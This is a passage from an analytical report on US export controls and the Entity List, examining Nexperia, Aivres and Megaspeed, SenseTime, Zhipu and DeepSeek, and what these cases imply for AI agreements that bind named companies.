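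BIS could also have settled the matter before it published the rule. American officials had discussed Nexperia with the Dutch three and a half months earlier. In that time, BIS could have agreed on conditions and a deadline with the Dutch government and included a conditional exclusion in Wingtech's entry when it released the rule. BIS had no such opportunity for the many affiliates that officials had not discussed with anyone.

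By 7 October the court had met much of the American demand, at least temporarily. Zhang was no longer in charge, and an administrator held nearly all of Wingtech's votes. The rule still applied to Nexperia because it is based on ownership, and the court stressed that the shares still belonged to Yuching. In the Rusal case, OFAC required Deripaska to give up both votes and shares. An exclusion for Nexperia would have had to be based on the transfer of votes alone, and the committee might have hesitated to rely on measures that a Dutch court could lift.

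Even a fast exclusion would probably have done little for carmakers. It would have secured Nexperia's American supplies, but China would still have objected to the Dutch order. An exclusion agreed over the summer might have prevented the crisis if it had reassured Zhang enough to leave the European factories alone. But the Americans wanted him replaced, so an exclusion on their terms might have provoked the same fight a few months earlier.

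### Two readings of the case

Critics of the rule see Nexperia as proof that automatic extension harms allies. *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company called the American measures "too broad and too heavy-handed". Tan argues that Washington used the coming rule more to coerce allies than to coordinate with them, and that allies harmed this way without consultation will eventually stop cooperating.

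The complaint about consultation is strong. Nexperia is a weaker example of another common objection, that ownership rules restrict companies officials never examined. American officials had looked at Nexperia closely enough to object to its chief executive. If the rule restricted thousands of companies, as WireScreen and Kharon estimated, most of them can't have received that kind of attention. Few of them could count on a government to negotiate for them or carmakers to complain when their deliveries stopped.

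Others conclude that the ownership was the danger. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes the dispute as fundamentally about who owns factories and can shut off supplies. The evidence against Zhang supports this view, although the court's investigation may not confirm its provisional findings. The Dutch government feared that Europe would lose factories and patents, whereas BIS wanted to keep American goods from reaching Wingtech. The court's published doubts concern conflicts of interest and management, not American goods. But an owner who can move a factory's machines to China can presumably move its American equipment too.

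Nexperia's ownership only partly explains the shortages. China could stop exports from the Dongguan plant because it is in China, and could have done so even if the plant had a Dutch owner. Selling Nexperia to European investors would not remove that risk as long as most of its chips passed through Chinese plants.

If the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January 2027, it will again restrict both parts of Nexperia, because Wingtech still owns them. A test based on control might restrict only the Chinese part, since the court's appointees run the Dutch part and say Wingtech controls the Chinese one. Wingtech says the appointees proposed a similar division, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest of Nexperia. The rule would no longer cover those remaining companies if Wingtech and other listed owners held less than half of them.

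Wingtech rejected the proposal as expropriation. The appointees deny preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company, but they have begun asking investors whether they would be interested in a majority or minority stake. They also oppose returning control to Wingtech, partly because export controls in several countries could then make it hard for Nexperia to keep operating.

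## Aivres and Megaspeed: AI chips bought through unlisted companies

The Affiliates Rule restricted a Dutch maker of car chips because of its Chinese owner, but not Aivres, a California server company whose Chinese parent has been on the Entity List since 2023. Aivres has exported billions of dollars' worth of servers, many with Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. One of its customers was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials began investigating in 2024 and listed only in November 2026.

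### From Inspur to Aivres

BIS listed the server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 because of its business with the Chinese military. Soon afterwards its California subsidiary, also called Inspur, changed its name to Aivres. A New York Times investigation published on 6 September 2026 found that Aivres had kept the same offices and workforce, according to Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026).

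The reporters reviewed corporate documents, supply contracts and thousands of shipping records, and visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports that from April 2024 to February 2026 Aivres's exports of advanced technology to Southeast Asia came to at least $5.6 billion. More than $3 billion of this was in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. US rules restrict the export of these chips to China.

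The new name didn't change the subsidiary's legal position, because BIS had not listed it under the old one, but it may have helped commercially. A bank or freight forwarder that searched the Entity List for "Inspur" would have found the parent and had to ask questions, while a search for "Aivres" would have returned nothing.

### Whether the servers reached China

Summaries of the Times investigation disagree about where the servers ended up. According to Prokerala, they went to Southeast Asia and were then diverted to China. Pao writes only that they served Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The difference matters because sending a Blackwell server to China requires a licence, but at the time, renting its computing power to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia generally did not.

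A fuller summary by the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) suggests an explanation, describing two supply routes. The first took the equipment to data centres and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which provide cloud computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. The second led to Maginfra, a company in China that imported servers worth more than $700 million from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of these servers had prices that matched those of high-end AI equipment.

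Prokerala's version seems to combine the two routes. More likely, Aivres's servers went to Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers used at least some of them remotely, while Maginfra probably brought advanced AI servers into China. Prices are only indirect evidence of what a machine contains, and none of the summaries traces Maginfra's servers back to Aivres.

Maginfra has no formal tie to Inspur, but it has state backing and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. This evidence is similar to that about Changkuai and Rithmax, and no more conclusive. The Times also found that Chinese universities, some of them involved in defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had jointly built and that contained advanced chips. The joint servers are stronger evidence of cooperation than the nearby address, but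 they do not prove that Inspur controls Maginfra.

### Why the Entity List did not apply to Aivres

The Entity List requires a licence for exports, for re-exports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. When Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California, the sale is between two American companies and within the United States, so it does not require this licence unless Nvidia knows that the chips are going on to a listed party abroad.

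BIS cannot solve the problem by listing Aivres, because it cannot list American companies, and the Affiliates Rule also exempts them. By contrast, if OFAC had put Inspur Group on the SDN List, the 50 percent rule would have blocked Aivres automatically, assuming Inspur owns at least half of it.

Aivres did not need an Entity List licence to export to Megaspeed, because Megaspeed was not on the list during the 23 months the Times examined.

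BIS arguably has good reason to exempt American companies from listing. It lists foreign firms largely because it cannot supervise them, but it can demand an American exporter's records, inspect its premises and refer it for prosecution. It can tell Aivres that sales to a particular foreign customer need a licence. It can also issue a denial order against an American firm, although this normally requires a conviction or evidence of a violation.

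These powers help only if officials use them in time. Liberty Times reports that federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business but that their progress is unclear. Journalists could reconstruct much of the trade from shipping records, so it was not especially well hidden.

### The listings of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, the day it listed Nettrix, BIS also listed six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. Inspur had been listed for two years, but its entry had not covered these subsidiaries.

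The additions closed a large gap in Asia but could not include Aivres, the subsidiary in California. According to the Times' figures, Aivres kept exporting for at least another eleven months.

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified a second American customer with a Chinese owner. RiCloud AI, in San Jose, belongs to Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its incorporation, according to ChinaTechNews's (2026) summary of the investigation, and later gained "preferred" status, which brings priority access to advanced chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. RiCloud is a weaker example than Aivres because CBS did not find that its parent was listed, only that it was Chinese and that its chief executive had studied at a military college.

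### What Aivres and Nvidia replied

Aivres, Inspur and Maginfra did not answer the Times' questions. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the company does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to make sure sales comply with US export controls.

Nvidia may be right that its sales to Aivres were lawful, but it did not explain in its reply how it weighs a partner's parent being on the Entity List. CBS found Aivres listed as an "elite" partner, the highest tier. In May 2026, Nvidia named Aivres among more than 20 companies putting servers with Nvidia's next generation of AI technology into full production.

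### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that fills data centres with AI chips and rents out their computing power. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, when the business split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

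The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. The official chronology comes from a joint statement by Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026), and the rest comes from later reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into possible export control violations |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
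| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes over the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves, by Megaspeed's account |
| 17 November 2026 | The two departments publish their statement |
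| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule that lists Megaspeed and six other companies |

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the listing, and this was probably the more important restriction during that time. But it was a private decision that bound only Nvidia. A server maker that already held Nvidia chips did not need an Entity List licence to supply Megaspeed, and might not have known that Nvidia had stopped.

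Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang no longer had a role there and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to the Taiwanese site yam News (2026). It has also argued that the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. The company had not been publicly charged by the time of the listing.

### Seven companies in three countries

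According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), every entry in the rule requires a licence for all items under US export rules and carries a presumption of denial.

| Listed under | Company | Alias in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | 7Road International |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | |
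| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | 7Road International |

Only three of the seven names include "Megaspeed", so an exporter who searched for that word would miss the other four, just as a search for "Huawei" would miss its less obvious affiliates. The alias helps anyone whose records still show the business under its former name. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, even though "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian limited company, so a supplier who checked only the Indonesian entries would not find it.

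BIS based all seven listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not state that any diversion had taken place, or name a chip, shipment or customer, which leaves the companies with little to rebut when they ask for removal. BIS had used much the same reasoning for Huawei's affiliates in 2019.

### Apex and Alibaba

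The rule does not mention Alibaba or name any parent for Apex Enterprise Solutions, so someone who read only the rule would not learn that BIS had listed part of one of China's largest technology groups.

Reuters identified Apex as an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba's response supports this. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that Alibaba would use all legal avenues to protect its own rights and reputation, which would be a strange response if the companies were unrelated. Neither the reports nor the notice gives the size of Alibaba's stake.

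A week after the listing, Reuters described internal Megaspeed records that show how the companies might be connected. The News International's *Megaspeed's $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026) reports that the records cover 110 contracts approved in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Apex appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

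AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) also links Megaspeed to a supplier with ties to Inspur. The Times had already found that Aivres's servers went to Megaspeed and to another cloud company, Aolani. Aivres, a listed company's American subsidiary, thus supplied Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that provided computing power to a Chinese technology group. Neither these two firms nor the Chinese group was on the Entity List while the Times was tracking the shipments. Aolani is not among the seven companies BIS listed in November.

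The $13.3 billion total adds up contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count the same purchase more than once. The records also include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The total indicates how large Megaspeed's business was on paper, not the value of the chips that arrived.

If Apex paid the deposits as a future customer, an Alibaba company was helping to finance the data centres it planned to use. An ownership test would not detect that kind of influence, because a customer can pay for most of a supplier's equipment without owning any of its shares. BIS could still name Apex, but Apex's entry does not restrict Alibaba or its other subsidiaries, and the Affiliates Rule would not change this.

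### Who owns Megaspeed

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records to trace smuggling, examined three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It measured two using documented purchases and shipments.

| Route | What C4ADS found | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips | $1.7 million |
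| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments | About $13.4 million |

C4ADS's example of the third route, opaque ownership, was Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The two documented routes together come to about 0.3 percent of that sum. C4ADS believes its counts fall far short of the real trade because they include only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. Even so, any estimate of the trade's size depends heavily on whether Megaspeed was an ordinary cloud company or a front.

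C4ADS does not settle that question. It found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, a phrase that could cover anything from a state shareholder to an investor with relatives in Shanghai.

Megaspeed's ownership matters because of a chip rule separate from the Entity List. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If Megaspeed had such a parent, its suppliers may have needed licences from the start. The rule might not have applied if Megaspeed's owners were private individuals with Chinese connections, because it depends on where the parent company is based, not where the shareholders come from. The split from 7Road, if real, could therefore have made a large legal difference.

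A more direct reason for suspicion is Bloomberg's finding that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. The chips should not have been there without a licence, but Huang's link to the site does not establish that they came through Megaspeed.

### How long the listings took

Megaspeed's case took longer than some others, though the starting points differ.

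| Company | First known warning | BIS's response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophgo | TechInsights finds a TSMC chip in a Huawei processor, October 2024 | Listed January 2025 | About three months |
| Nettrix | The New York Times publishes its investigation, August 2024 | Listed March 2025 | Less than eight months |
| Six Inspur subsidiaries | BIS lists their parent, March 2023 | Listed March 2025 | Two years |
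| Megaspeed | Commerce opens an investigation, 2024 | Listed November 2026 | Roughly two to three years |
| Aivres | BIS lists its parent, March 2023 | None, because BIS cannot list it | More than three and a half years so far |

The first two rows start with public findings, so officials may have suspected those companies earlier. The Megaspeed date comes from the government. BIS knew of the problem for nearly two years or more, so a failure to notice the company can't explain the delay.

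A criminal investigation can be a good reason to delay a listing, because a suspect who learns of the listing may destroy documents or move the goods. Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). But this argument is much weaker after June 2025, when federal agents entered Megaspeed's premises and questioned its chief executive. A prosecution also does not prevent a listing, as BIS showed with Huawei.

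The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce had stopped its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. Commerce officials responded that the official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. The public record does not show which account is correct. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged Commerce's handling of the case.

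Publicity probably hastened the decision. On 10 November, Megaspeed was still not on the list but was already at the centre of a scandal over Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. BIS filed the rule less than two weeks later. It may have been preparing the listing before the scandal, but it has published no new fact that would explain why the risk was significant in November 2026 but not in June 2025.

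### What a listing can do after delivery

A listing does not recover or disable chips already delivered, and it does not always stop those in transit. When BIS listed 82 entities in March 2025, including the Inspur subsidiaries, it allowed goods already aboard a carrier to arrive for about another month, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exports restricted to 82 more entities*.

The listing's most certain effect is on future purchases. American companies now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*), and so do foreign sellers of goods that fall under US export rules. Nvidia's refusal to supply Megaspeed was voluntary, but the licence requirement is binding on all these sellers. Losing access to new hardware could be serious for a company that has contracted to provide computing capacity through 2028.

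The restriction also applies to spare parts, networking equipment and controlled software. A large group of AI servers needs all of these, because processors fail and network links need replacing. Megaspeed's existing machines can keep running after the listing, but they will become harder to maintain and expand. How quickly this matters depends on how many spares the company has, which outsiders don't know.

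The listing does much less to restrict how the chips are used, and does not by itself prevent Megaspeed from renting its servers to Chinese developers. In early November, those developers were rushing to secure Nvidia capacity because they feared that Washington would restrict remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, a week before it listed Megaspeed, and that rule may affect Apex's contracts more than the listing does.

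Megaspeed might also sell its servers. A buyer in Malaysia would not need a licence merely because Megaspeed was the seller, but moving the servers to China would require one under the chip controls, whoever sold them. General Prohibition 10 would bar a buyer, repair firm or bank from handling or financing the chips if it knew they had originally been exported illegally. But BIS has alleged only a risk, which gives a buyer reason to investigate but does not identify which servers, if any, were exported illegally.

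Prosecutors could go further than BIS if they proved a crime, since a court can impose fines and order property forfeited. They would need cooperation from the countries where the servers are. Singapore's police took part in the June 2025 inspection, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the listing that Singapore did not want companies using it to get around American export controls. Officials would also have to find the servers, which could be in any of several countries by then.

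## SenseTime, Zhipu and DeepSeek: AI developers and the Entity List

The Entity List also names companies that develop AI models. BIS has listed one subsidiary of SenseTime, which is known for facial recognition, and ten companies in the Zhipu group, which develops large language models. According to Reuters, the End-User Review Committee also approved listing the AI startup DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held the listing back.

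### An entry for "Sense Time"

On 9 October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese parties over the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, and eight were companies that BIS accused of enabling the abuses. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists SenseTime only as "Sense Time", with a single address in a Beijing science park and no aliases.

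SenseTime is a group of companies, and the entry did not make clear which of them BIS meant. In its first response, SenseTime (2019) wrote about the decision as if it concerned the whole group.

Eight months later, BIS's June 2020 notice, also titled *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), made Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd. the main name in the entry. It listed "Sense Time" and "Beijing Shangtang Technology Development Co., Ltd.", which uses the group's Chinese name, as aliases. The address stayed the same. Another BIS notice that July changed only the licensing policy, easing it for items needed to fight infectious disease, for this entry and 36 others.

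The June change added names, and Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* notes that the new wording appeared to include more of the group. But SenseTime's law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, concluded that the entry covered only the Beijing subsidiary.

The law firm's reading fits the "legally distinct" standard better. An alias is another name for the listed party, and that party was now a specific company. Asked about the case for Axios' *Scoop* (2021), a Commerce Department spokesperson also referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List".

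BIS may not have intended to leave the rest of the group unrestricted. In the same notice, it changed the listed name of a surveillance-camera maker from "Hikvision" to "Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd.", so officials may just have been filling in legal names. But Hikvision's full name was that of the group's parent company, while SenseTime's was that of a subsidiary.

The alias still causes trouble for exporters because the whole group uses the SenseTime name. A supplier that receives an order from Shanghai SenseTime, for example, has to investigate before shipping because the company's name nearly matches a listed one.

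### What SenseTime told investors

In a prospectus filed in August 2021 for a Hong Kong share offering, SenseTime said the Entity List designation had not materially harmed the parent company's business, and that it had introduced export control checks across the group as a precaution. It also warned that suppliers might scrutinise it more closely, and that the designation of other subsidiaries or the entire group could seriously disrupt its work.

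Outsiders could not easily tell the business of the listed subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, from that of the group's other companies. SenseTime described its Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen companies to investors in the same way, as sellers of software and related services. Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents that the group considered material. The surveillance news site IPVM noticed that the copyright notice on SenseTime's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021 but Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day the group filed its prospectus.

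Axios describes this as a strategy to bypass the restrictions. The evidence for evasion is weaker than with Nettrix, because SenseTime did not need to create a new company. Its Shanghai and Shenzhen subsidiaries already existed in 2019, and BIS could have listed them then or since. The location of the patents also proves little, because an entry restricts what Beijing SenseTime can receive and still lets it license its patents to the rest of the group.

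The greater risk is that American goods move in the other direction. If Shanghai SenseTime buys an American server and passes it to Beijing SenseTime, the transfer needs a licence, but the seller may never find out. Even if the Affiliates Rule returned, it would do little about this, because it does not cover a listed company's parent or sister companies.

The Treasury caused SenseTime more immediate trouble on 10 December 2021, when it put SenseTime Group Limited on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies in the middle of the share offering. Americans are barred from trading the public shares of companies on the list, but SenseTime Group Limited was a wholly owned subsidiary and had none. According to SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), its lawyers believed that Americans could still buy shares in the parent company.

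SenseTime nevertheless postponed the offering and refunded applicants, as it announced in *Expected Publication of a Supplemental Prospectus and Postponement of the Listing* (2021). It excluded American investors from the new offering, citing the changing US rules. The Treasury's action therefore changed who could take part, even though the lawyers had concluded that it did not restrict the shares on sale.

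US departments have now named three different companies in the group.

| List | Company named | Date | What the list mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's Entity List | Beijing SenseTime, a subsidiary | October 2019, as "Sense Time" | Exports to the company |
| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary | December 2021 | American investment in its public shares |
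| Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies | SenseTime Group Inc., the parent | January 2025 | Defense Department purchases |

SenseTime reported that its revenue rose by 33 percent in 2025 to a record of more than 5 billion yuan. Generative AI brought in 72.4 percent of that, according to KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*, while computer vision, the business that led to the Entity List entry, grew by only 3.4 percent. In April 2026 the group raised another HK$3.23 billion, partly to expand its AI computing infrastructure, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

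These figures are consistent with what SenseTime told investors about the listing, but they do not prove it. The group still loses money, and it might have grown faster with unrestricted access to American technology.

### Zhipu and its subsidiaries

BIS was more precise when it listed Zhipu on 16 January 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives ten companies their own entries. The main one is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd., with the aliases "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd." The other nine are:

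- Beijing Zhipu Future, Beijing Zhipu Linghang and Beijing Zhipu Qingyan
- Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang, Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu and Shenzhen Zhipu Future
- Beijing Lingxin Intelligent, Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent and Nanjing Zhihu Information, whose names do not include "Zhipu"

An address can help identify affiliates with less obvious names. Beijing Yuanyin, for example, shares room 801 of a Beijing office building with Beijing Zhipu Future.

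BIS accused all ten of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, but did not name any project or military customer. Exporters need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS refuses applications by default.

Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology for large models. Geopolitechs published the statement, in which Zhipu described the other listed companies as its subsidiaries. Zhipu had reason to reassure its customers, but its claim about the effect on its business is plausible because, as TechCentral pointed out at the time, US controls on chip exports to China already limited its access to the most advanced hardware.

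### Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas

Zhipu now uses several names. In March 2025 it converted from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company, a step towards selling shares to the public, according to DIGITIMES. Its English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited, but its Chinese name still contains "Beijing Zhipu Huazhang", as Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* shows. It uses the name Z.ai with customers, according to Conventus Law.

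The Entity List restricts a company whatever it calls itself, so trading under a new brand is not in itself evasion. Converting into a joint-stock company does not create a new legal person under Chinese law. Zhipu has also been open about the connection between its names. The January 2025 notice already listed "Knowledge Atlas" as an alias, and the company's stock exchange filings give its Chinese name.

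A new name would help with evasion if Zhipu used it to hide its identity from a supplier. Even if Zhipu did not intend to deceive anyone, a supplier could miss the listing because the January 2025 entry does not include "Z.ai". BIS could add the brand as an alias, but only by a unanimous vote.

However, Zhipu's entries would not cover a new subsidiary while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended. If the rule returned, it would cover the subsidiary, because BIS has listed the company at the top of the Zhipu group. BIS has not listed the company at the top of the SenseTime group.

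### Zhipu's shares, chips and models

Being on the Entity List has not prevented Zhipu from raising money. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about HK$4.35 billion, according to Conventus Law. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025) reports that Zhipu expected to become the first publicly listed company of its kind in the world. Later in 2026 it sold new shares for about HK$31.41 billion, or US$4 billion. It also plans to list in Shanghai, according to Wu and Singh's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*.

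The Entity List restricts exports, so investors do not need a BIS licence to buy Zhipu's shares. Zhipu can spend the money it raises on Chinese chips, staff or rented computing power, but it cannot buy American servers without a licence.

Six days after its planned stock market debut, Zhipu announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhipu itself called it the first state-of-the-art Chinese multimodal model trained on domestic hardware, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). GLM-Image shows that a developer on the Entity List can train a useful model on chips from another company on the list, but it does not show which chips Zhipu uses for its large language models.

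Those chips may have contained foreign technology, because TSMC had made components for some of Huawei's Ascend processors. But if a Chinese factory makes a chip that falls outside US export rules, Huawei can sell it to Zhipu without a licence, even though BIS has listed both.

Zhipu has also continued to publish open-source models, including GLM-Image and two released in April 2025, three months after BIS listed the company.

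### The decision on DeepSeek and CXMT

Reuters reported on 17 June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration held off on the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The licence requirement begins when BIS publishes an entry, not when the committee approves it, so exporters could keep supplying DeepSeek and CXMT on the same terms as before. They also had no way of knowing that officials had found reasons to restrict both firms.

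The public case against DeepSeek was more limited. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The committee's evidence remains confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether it was stronger.

The account of the delay comes from two unnamed people, but it fits the administration's other actions. The administration had suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the trade truce, and BIS had been adding few companies to the Entity List. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had still added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its list of Chinese military companies earlier in June, but that list does not impose an export licence requirement.

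Beijing objected to both kinds of list, but a Chinese academic quoted by Global Times called the reported delay a positive signal for US-China relations. Better relations are the best argument for waiting, since China had already shown that it could respond to US controls by restricting rare earths. But the delay also gave the companies time to stockpile, and the Reuters report gave them clear warning that they might need to.

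BIS listed Megaspeed and a reported Alibaba subsidiary in November 2026, so the administration was still willing to list at least some companies with Chinese connections.

A listing would probably hurt CXMT more than DeepSeek. CXMT makes memory chips, so it needs a steady supply of machines, spare parts and materials, and it may still be able to buy many of these from American companies. DeepSeek mainly needs computing power. The chip controls already limit which chips it can buy, and it can also get computing power without buying chips.

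### What a listing restricts in an AI developer

| What the developer wants to do | Does its Entity List entry restrict this? | Other US restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips, servers or other items subject to US export rules | Yes, and BIS usually refuses a licence | Chip controls cover the most advanced AI chips for any buyer in China |
| Train models on chips it already owns | No, but new American spare parts need a licence | General Prohibition 10 may apply if the chips were exported illegally |
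| Buy chips that fall outside US export rules | No | None from the chip's origin alone |
| Rent computing power | Generally not | BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access |
| Sell shares | No | The Treasury can restrict American investment |
| Publish model weights | No | None from the Entity List |

A listing takes time to affect a developer that already has enough chips, because the developer can keep training and improving models on them for years. The listing matters more when the developer needs a larger cluster for its next model or when its machines start to fail. Even then, it adds little if the chip controls already prevent the developer from buying what it needs. It has more effect on purchases of less advanced chips and ordinary equipment, which unlisted Chinese companies can buy without a licence.

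Developers can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. It has used at least eight cloud suppliers, of which five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore and one is incorporated in both countries. If BIS listed a company like MiniMax, the listing would mainly restrict purchases that the company does not make.

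Renting chips has generally fallen outside the Entity List's restrictions because the chips stay with the cloud company. A licence is required if a listed developer is the chips' end-user, but the export regulations define an end-user as someone who both receives and ultimately uses an item. A tenant in Beijing can use a server in Malaysia without receiving it. This distinction is harder to defend when one tenant pays large deposits towards a data centre and reserves most of its capacity, because the tenant then gets much of what it would have gained by buying the chips.

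Before BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, a cloud company could approve a Chinese customer if the chips would stay abroad and the customer was not on the Entity List. The company now also has to check the new rule, which BIS may still revise after considering public comments.

A listing restricts what a developer receives, but it does not stop the developer from publishing model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. An American company or a Chinese laboratory with its own chips can download Zhipu's open models without an Entity List licence. A listed developer can also download most open-source software and models from the United States, because US export rules generally do not cover published software. BIS can make it harder for Zhipu to train its next model, but it cannot use the Entity List to withdraw models that Zhipu has already released.

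## What the cases imply for AI agreements that bind companies

An agreement that put duties on named AI developers would have to handle the same corporate changes as the export lists. The table compares five tests for whether a restriction follows a business through each change, with a case for each result. Under a succession test, the restriction applies to a company that has taken over a restricted firm's assets or staff. Under an activity test, it depends on what a company does or buys, regardless of who the company is, as with the US controls on advanced chips.

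| Change | Named identity | 50 percent ownership | Control | Succession to assets or staff | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary | Not covered (SMIC's later subsidiaries) | Covered (Nexperia, while the Affiliates Rule applied) | Usually covered, but perhaps not Nexperia's Dutch part | Covered if it takes over existing work (OMM's new shipowners) | Covered for the most advanced machines (SMIC) |
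| New name | Covered, but easy to miss (Zhipu as Z.ai) | Same result as before (Aivres) | Same result as before (Aivres) | Same result as before (Aivres) | Covered for advanced chips (Zhipu as Z.ai) |
| Sold business | Not covered (Honor) | Not covered after the sale (xFusion) | No public evidence after the sale (Honor) | Covered even if the sale was genuine (Honor, xFusion) | Covered for advanced chips (xFusion) |
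| New firm founded by former staff | Not covered (Nettrix) | Not covered, if Sugon's denial is true (Nettrix) | Possible but unproven (Nettrix) | Covered from its first day (Nettrix) | Covered for advanced chips (Nettrix) |

None of the tests handles all four changes well. A succession test cannot distinguish Nettrix from Honor. An activity test gives the same result in every row because it doesn't depend on who the buyer is, but it covers only the activity it describes, so Nettrix could still buy less advanced chips.

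### Proposals to regulate the developer

The main argument for attaching AI rules to companies comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that compares AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank itself because a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

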